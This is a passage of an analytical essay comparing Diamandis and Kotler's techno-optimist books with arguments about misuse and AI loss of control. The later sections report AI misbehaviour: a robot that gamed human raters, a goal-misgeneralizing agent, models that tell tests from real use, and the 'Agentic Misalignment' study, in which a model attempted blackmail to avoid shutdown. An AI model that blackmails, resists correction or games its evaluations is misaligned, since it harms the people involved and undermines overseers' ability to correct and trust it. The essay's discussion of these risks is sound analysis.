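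Google Flu Trends, one of their examples, tried to spot outbreaks from people's searches. It badly overestimated flu in the winter of 2012–13, and Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. COVID-19 was a harder test of the whole idea. Warnings spread faster than the virus, but by March 2020 it had still reached more than 100 countries, and the first widely used vaccines took most of a year. Unlike a software update, which a computer can install overnight, a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

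Such defenses also need funding, so protection can get worse even as the technology gets cheaper every year. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a Trump administration budget request that would have halved the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and taken $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys finished medical countermeasures.

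### One user in ten million

*Abundance* has a chapter praising the "DIY innovator," the amateur or small team that uses cheap tools to do what once took a government or a large company. In 2026 Kotler and Diamandis also wrote that individuals can now solve problems that "previously only belonged to governments." The tools that make this possible are also available to attackers.

Suppose one user in ten million would do grave harm with some technology. Among a million users, the expected number of attackers is 0.1, so there is about a 10 percent chance of having even one. Among a billion users, the expected number is 100. Wide access makes it nearly certain that there will be an attacker, even though the technology is no more dangerous in any one person's hands.

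This assumes that later users are as likely to be malicious as early ones, and that anyone who wants to do harm is able to. For biological weapons, the main doubt has been whether attackers have the ability. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Combating Terrorism Center's interview with Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, the interviewer noted that, with few exceptions, these weapons have not become a viable threat from non-state groups. Endy questioned whether the explanation was scientific at all. If only one in a hundred would-be attackers had the necessary skill and patience, the 100 attackers would fall to 1, and if defenses then stopped 90 percent of attempts, the expected number of successful attacks would be back to 0.1.

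But those obstacles can shrink. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* describes biological equipment as getting smaller, cheaper and more accessible, much as computers did between the mainframe and the laptop. Each step makes it a little less safe to assume that attackers lack the means.

Wide access also produces more defenders. Rob Carlson, a synthetic biologist quoted in the appendix, argues that open and widely distributed technical ability is the best resource against biological threats. He is right that most of the billion users mean no harm and that some will help. Whether they can help enough depends on the kind of damage. A bank can survive a hundred frauds, but a single contagious pathogen that gets past the defenses can spread by itself. Diamandis and Kotler remark that cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year and nobody wants to ban them.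 But because car crashes don't spread as a pathogen does, one year's death toll is a good guide to the next, while past deaths from biological attacks are not a good guide to future ones.

### AI and attackers in 2026

The concern has become most visible in hacking. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open AI models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency did not consider them novel and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

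Cheap tools did increase the number of attacks, as one would expect from Joy's argument about access, but defenses were also available, as Diamandis and Kotler would expect. Goodman had told them that 95 percent of successful hacks exploited old flaws that already had a fix, and he proposed automatic updates. Fourteen years later, the main weakness is still that people and companies don't apply the protection they have, and faster attackers leave them less time to do it.

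The biological evidence is more mixed. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues gave AI models and expert virologists practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 percent correctly, while the experts averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their own specialties. However, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped people do the laboratory work itself. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of tasks with AI help or with only the internet. About 5 percent of those with AI help completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

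The trial is good news, but it used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable. It also tested novices, and someone with laboratory training who lacks one piece of expertise might gain more from an AI adviser than a beginner who can't yet handle the equipment.

### Surveillance and weapons as miracles

*We Are as Gods* returns to these dangers in its chapter on the dark side of abundance. Claus Volko, who reviewed the book on a personal blog, says the chapter covers potential abuse by terrorists. In their own summary of the dark side, Kotler and Diamandis list political polarization, poor mental health, carbon emissions and unemployment, but not weapons or hacking.

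The first chapter presents some of the same technologies as achievements. Diamandis and Kotler count 83 miracles in the Old Testament, sort them into ten categories and list modern equivalents for each. Under "Judgment Miracles" they include facial recognition and predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast crime, and say such systems prevent crime. They also include autonomous weapons there because these "identify and engage threats at machine speed." Under "Victory-in-Battle Miracles," they credit cyber warfare with crippling an enemy's infrastructure without traditional combat.

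The list is partly playful and is meant to show how much power people now have, but it describes every weapon from its owner's point of view. In 2012 Kotler and Diamandis treated attacks on power grids and air traffic control as a threat to their readers, but in 2026 they list crippling infrastructure as a miracle, although the people who lose electricity may include hospital patients. The entry on policing also leaves out the point of view of the people being policed. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, after facial recognition software matched his driver's license photo to a shoplifter. Software that identifies "threats" at machine speed can make the same kind of mistake when it is connected to a weapon.

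Diamandis and Kotler were already at ease with surveillance in the first book. They suggested that the loss of privacy caused by social media and web searches might protect freedom and health, because a would-be terrorist leaves electronic traces. But a system that looks for attackers in this way can flag far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose it watches a billion users, 100 of whom are attackers, and correctly flags 99 percent of the attackers while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and about 10 million innocent people. Investigators would need other evidence to tell them apart, and a government that wanted to harass its critics could pick them from the list.

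Chet Bowers, a writer on education and the environment, predicted in *Review of Abundance* (2014) that the digital revolution would make life in a police state more likely. He thought the first book was too optimistic and complained that Diamandis and Kotler had treated the dangers as an afterthought. He singled out their claim that "putting the brakes on technology just won't work" and compared their closing remarks to "Let them eat cake." Bowers gave little argument for his prediction and spent most of the review on the loss of cultural traditions. He overlooked the passage on privacy, which would have been his best evidence.

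Kirkus, which found the 2026 book lively and worthwhile, warned that skeptical readers might object to its "sanguine treatment of surveillant data collection." The same review found the question of control missing, and that question matters as much for misuse as for inequality. If everyone has a dangerous tool, the number of attackers grows with the number of users, but limiting it to a few companies or governments leaves everyone else dependent on their restraint. The authors' own summary comes closest to a reply when it calls for "scaling responsibility" to keep pace with technology, which addresses how people should behave once they have power but leaves open who should have it and who could take it away.

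### Cooperation at scale

Kotler, who narrates the summary, proposes cooperation as the remedy. He argues that the unintended consequences of abundance are global coordination problems that nobody can solve alone, and that without much better cooperation abundance "will collapse under its own weight." He cites COVID-19, when scientists shared the virus's genome within days and regulators sped up approvals, resulting in the fastest vaccine development in history. The cooperation then vanished, and Kotler concludes that cooperation on this scale is possible but unstable.

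During the lockdowns, Kotler explained the same success differently. The European's *The future is upon us* quotes him as saying that 71 vaccines were in the pipeline within three weeks and calling this "converging exponential [technology] at work." Both explanations are partly right. Quick sequencing and years of earlier vaccine research made rapid development possible, and shared data helped researchers achieve it. Governments also spent billions on doses before anyone knew whether they would work. But cooperation was patchy even at its height, since rich countries bought most of the early supply.

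Kotler's boldest claim is that cooperation at scale has become "a trainable capability," because neuroscientists can now track and train its roots in the brain. He mentions synchronized brain activity, group flow (a state of shared absorption in a task) and technologies that expand empathy, but cites no study in the summary. Laboratory research does link synchronized brain activity to better teamwork, but most of it involves pairs or small groups who already have a common task. Their situation is very different from that of rival governments that distrust each other. Empathy also does little to stop a terrorist who doesn't want to cooperate, and a team of attackers could use the same training.

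Governments usually cooperate when they can check on one another and expect to gain from it, which is why Joy wrote at length about verification. The relinquishment he proposed would be a form of cooperation at scale. In 2012 Diamandis and Kotler dismissed it largely because research stopped in one country would move to another. If countries can learn to act together as reliably as Kotler hopes, that objection becomes much weaker, and some restrictions that the first book ruled out become practical.

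## Loss of control and extinction: the books beside AI safety research

Besides misuse by people who want to do harm, AI safety researchers worry about harm that nobody intends. An AI system may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers and users did not want. If it is also very capable, people may lose the ability to correct it or switch it off. The researchers who fear this most think it could end in human extinction. They usually have in mind superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task.

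### What the four books say

Joy had feared that intelligent robots would displace humans altogether, but when Diamandis and Kotler discuss robotics and AI in their 2012 reply to him, they write about unemployment. *Bold* has no chapter on dangers. In the 2020 book, they discuss existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and propose long-term vision, prevention and better governance. This advice is more useful for asteroids than for misalignment, because a government that wanted to prevent misalignment would still need a way to find out what an AI system's aims are. Stephen Hicks, who summarized the 2020 book for The Atlas Society, singled out a different worry, the use of AI by police and armies, for example in a drone that can follow a sprinter through dense forest.

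*We Are as Gods* devotes much more space to AI. Its second part opens with a chapter called "One Billion Times Smarter" and, according to Volko, begins with the history of AI since the 1950s. Kirkus compares the book with warnings from Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. The review says Diamandis and Kotler acknowledge such anxieties but stay optimistic, placing their hopes in closer collaboration between people and machines. But in *The Future of Human Performance*, a Fresh Consulting podcast interview, Kotler says that he and Diamandis are on opposite sides about AI and tell their readers so.

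In their first chapter, Kotler and Diamandis complain that headlines dwell on AI's threat to human survival. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published a month before the book, describes nearly the opposite. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, but most people then moved on and started using AI for work and to plan children's birthday parties.

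### Kotler: overhyped technology, endangered species

Kotler and Diamandis debated the matter in June 2025 on Diamandis's podcast, Moonshots, with Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X. Kotler called AI "massively overhyped" and gave three reasons: text he had polished with AI did not hold up when a good editor read it, he had heard the same excitement about blockchain and the metaverse, and the people who talked loudest about AI were making a living from the excitement. Danaylov also uses the word "overhyped" when introducing his April 2026 interview with Kotler, and calls the backlash against AI a mark of sanity, but those are Danaylov's phrases, not Kotler's.

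Kotler also told Fresh Consulting that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would never reach superintelligence, and that anyone who thought otherwise knew nothing about neuroscience. He did expect superintelligence to arrive by another route. He also said that language models could not help a scientist at the cutting edge of a field. That now looks wrong, since AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that people had tried and failed to prove for decades. His point about salesmen is better, but it explains exaggerated claims about AI's abilities more easily than it explains warnings. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Kotler also has something to sell, since he trains people in flow and calls flow combined with AI "the ultimate job skill for the future."

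Kotler still sees serious danger. In the same debate he said that humans must learn to cooperate at scale or "we're going to die probably in the next 20 years." He meant climate change and plastic in the oceans as well as AI. He also recalled that while he and Diamandis were writing *Abundance* (2012), subtitled *The Future Is Better Than You Think*, they had privately wondered whether the real choice was "abundance or bust" but had not wanted to say so aloud.

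Kotler came closest to the safety researchers' concern when he joked that Facebook, a "pretty dumbass technology," was already a superintelligence and did about as much harm as good. A social network's software picks the posts that keep people on the site. The software has no malice, and its designers did not intend to make anyone miserable, but it maximizes something different from what its users would want for themselves. The misalignment argument applies the same reasoning to systems that can plan.

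### Diamandis: no off switch and a kind superintelligence

Diamandis thinks AI is much more powerful than Kotler does, and that nobody can stop it. On Moonshots he said that AI had no on-off switch, that investors were putting a billion dollars a day into it, and that he saw no action from the leaders of the free world. For the next few years he mainly fears malicious users. After that he hopes for a benevolent superintelligence that will stabilize the world, and he asked whether humanity could survive without one. Kotler replied that wanting to invent "a code god to save you from yourselves" was maybe the craziest thing he had heard since an AI company's chief scientist told an audience to trust him.

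Most safety researchers would side with Kotler here. Diamandis's hope depends on a superintelligence being kind, and he gave little reason to expect that. He said Hollywood imagines AI destroying humanity for our energy, when the world has so much abundance. But his own books explain why growth by doubling uses up abundance quickly. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If machines started at our current level and doubled their energy use every three years, after 39 years they would need about 164,000 terawatts, nearly all of that sunlight, including what now falls on farms. They could collect energy in space instead, but they would need some reason to leave ours alone.

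Gawdat argued that a highly intelligent AI would be kind. He said that intelligence brings order out of chaos, and that the highest intelligence does so with the least waste. An AI commander told to kill a million people would therefore find the instruction stupid and settle the dispute with the enemy's AI in a microsecond. But an efficient system wastes little in pursuing its aim, whatever the aim is, and it might count people among the waste. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general point in his orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Gawdat partly conceded this when he recalled another futurist's suggestion that AI would be likelier to kill us without noticing, as a walker treads on an anthill. Shapira, who campaigns on the danger, also argues that a superintelligence that doesn't already value humanity won't spare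 it.

Diamandis also expects AI to supply wisdom, a claim he made on Moonshots and defended at greater length a year later. In Into the Impossible's *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating* (2026), he told Keating, a physicist, that village elders are wise because they have seen many choices turn out well or badly, and that a superintelligence could simulate 100 billion scenarios and pick the one with the best outcome. Keating answered that wisdom also takes judgment and lived experience. A simpler objection is that ranking outcomes requires a standard, which simulation doesn't provide. A misaligned system has the wrong standard, so better simulations would only make it more effective at bringing about the wrong outcomes.

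Diamandis is also oddly relaxed about AI outliving humanity, which safety researchers would call a catastrophe. While speculating with Keating about why we meet no aliens, he described humans as "a transient boot disk for intelligence," something that starts the computer and is then no longer needed. Biology gives rise to AI, he said, and then "we will then disappear and the AI will persist." He did not seem to regard the disappearance as a problem to solve, though he may have had in mind people who upload their minds, which he expects some to do. Elsewhere in the conversation, he spoke of a responsibility to assure humanity's survival.

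### How training can produce aims that nobody chose

Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, rather than by writing aims into it. The score depends on what looks right to the person or program doing the scoring. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp an object by having people watch short clips and choose the better attempt. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

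Even an accurate score doesn't show which goal a system has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a video game in which the coin was always at the far right end of the level during training. The agent learned to dodge the obstacles and reach the coin every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right end. It could still dodge obstacles, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. The training scores could not have revealed this, because running right and collecting the coin had always earned the same reward.

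These failures did no damage because the systems were weak. A more capable system can do more harm with a wrong aim and may be harder to correct. A system can usually achieve more of its aim, whatever that is, if it stays switched on, has plenty of resources and keeps the aim unchanged. A system that understood its situation would therefore have a reason to resist correction, or to behave well until the tests were over, even if it felt no hatred or fear of death.

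*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, tested for such behavior by putting AI models in charge of email at a fictional company. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other options, and they reported no such behavior in real use. The experiment shows that a model can choose blackmail, but it does not measure how often one would do so in an ordinary office.

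Diamandis told this story to Keating, though he left out that the company was fictional. He added that Anthropic had since traced the behavior to dystopian stories about AI in the training data. His Future Vision XPRIZE invites people to make three-minute trailers for films about a hopeful future, and he therefore now wants the results to be used to train AI systems as well as shown to people.

If the diagnosis is right, it supports the safety researchers. Anthropic did not want a model that blackmails people, and it discovered the effect of the training data only by testing the finished model. Happier stories may well help with aims that a model copies from stories, especially if developers give them extra weight in training. But they can't be the whole remedy, because the robot that fooled the camera and the agent that ran past the coin had no stories to learn from and learned the wrong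 behavior from their rewards.

### The case for near-certain extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By "it" they mean a superintelligence built with anything like current methods. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares discussed the "alien drives" that emerge when developers grow an AI system instead of crafting it. His and Yudkowsky's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who had more surviving children. A taste for sugar helped because sugar provided energy. Humans then invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Selection for reproduction had produced creatures that want other things, and nobody could have predicted the details. Yudkowsky and Soares expect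 a superintelligence to want equally strange things and to use the Earth's resources to get them.

One good objection is that developers, unlike evolution, can test a system, study its workings and train it again. Another is that language models learn from an enormous record of what people value, and most of the time they behave accordingly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this kind of correction works only while a failure is survivable. A system too weak to take over gives limited evidence about how one strong enough to do so would behave, and the stronger system's first failure would leave nobody to learn from it. The reply is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't establish that "everyone dies," because it doesn't show that aims learned by weaker systems must fail to carry over to stronger ones.

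These two also don't fit the theory that alarm about the future comes from negativity bias. The podcast episode *The AI Doomers* (2025) traces their movement back to the Extropians, extreme techno-optimists of the 1980s, and describes Yudkowsky as pivotal in the turn from optimism to alarm. Rudolf and Florence, in *Positive visions for AI*, likewise recall that Yudkowsky and his early circle were aiming for an intelligence explosion and the colonization of the universe. People who began with hopes as large as Diamandis's changed their minds because of an argument. The argument may be wrong, but an overactive amygdala is a poor explanation for it. Rudolf and Florence share one of Diamandis's complaints, that hopeful visions of AI have shrunk as the technology has come closer.

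### How likely researchers think it is

Most experts are far less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats loss of control as a serious possibility on which informed people disagree widely. In February, the report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without supervision. It also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. AI systems have become considerably more capable in the ten months since.

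In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was 5 percent on most versions of the question. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, so many of those who fear extinction are, like Diamandis, optimists on balance. Researchers who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects, and small changes in wording changed the answers considerably. But the survey makes it hard to dismiss fear of extinction as an invention of journalists and film studios.

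Gawdat explained on Moonshots that a risk can matter even if it is less likely than not. People don't insure a car against a scratch, but they do insure it against a crash that would destroy it, and they don't wait until a crash is probable. Diamandis said that humanity was holding two futures at once, one brilliant and one dystopian, but did not say how likely he thought each was. When he mentioned *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which forecasters describe one path to disaster and one to a good outcome, he remarked, "this is Hollywood all over again." Resembling a film is not evidence that the forecasters made a mistake.

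He was blunter with Keating, who asked him about Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, which attacks Silicon Valley's plans for the future. "Oh my God, what a loser," Diamandis said, and pointed to the charts of falling child mortality and rising literacy in his own book. Becker also attacks Yudkowsky's predictions. But the charts would be no better as an answer to Yudkowsky, because they show the effects of technology that people could still switch off.

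### Cooperation, a freeze and the cost of delay

Kotler and the most worried safety researchers want similar things from governments. Kotler called for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to achieve global cooperation, and asked Diamandis why there was no XPRIZE for it. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Soares urged the United States, China and other countries to jointly stop the development of superintelligence. Kotler thinks the obstacle is people, who need more wisdom and better-trained minds. Soares sees a technical problem that even wise people could not yet solve, so they could agree about everything and still build a system with the wrong aims.

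Gawdat accepts that premise. He said that nobody has a technical answer to the existential risk, even if all of humanity decided to address it, and concluded that people might as well concentrate on more immediate dangers for now. Soares concludes instead that nobody should build the technology until somebody has an answer. Other researchers take a position between the two. They would continue building while testing each system, looking for ways to identify its aims from its internal workings, and slowing down when the results are bad.

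All these plans except Gawdat's depend on someone being able to slow AI down, and Diamandis denies that anyone can. His denial is less convincing for AI than it was for biology, because training the most advanced systems takes huge data centers full of chips that only a handful of companies can make. Inspectors could check the data centers and chips, though such limits would become less effective over time as better methods reduce the computing power needed. Diamandis also said that the United States and China were both rational actors that would not knowingly destroy themselves. If so, they could agree on a limit once they believed the danger was real.

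His better argument is that delaying AI would lead to preventable deaths. He told Keating that AI could already be the best diagnostician and the best educator, even if it never improved again. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million preventable deaths. People who dismiss this argument give too little weight to the sick.

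The same arithmetic gives a threshold for when a delay is worth it. Six million is 0.075 percent of the eight billion people now alive, so, counting only those people, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points. Both numbers are well below the 5 percent in Grace's survey. But a year's delay lowers the risk only if researchers use the year to make AI safer, and it could raise the risk if careful developers stop while careless ones catch up. An optimist and a safety researcher can disagree about whether a delay would help, and the answer depends more on politics and engineering than on mindset.

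Near the end of the debate, Kotler asked Gawdat and Diamandis whether they would move to a planet where AI was developing at a tenth of the speed. Gawdat said he would go back to 2016. Diamandis answered that today's AI had "all the upside and very little downside," and that his concern was the next two to five years. If he meant this, he had a reason to spread existing AI as widely as possible and to go slowly with whatever comes after it.
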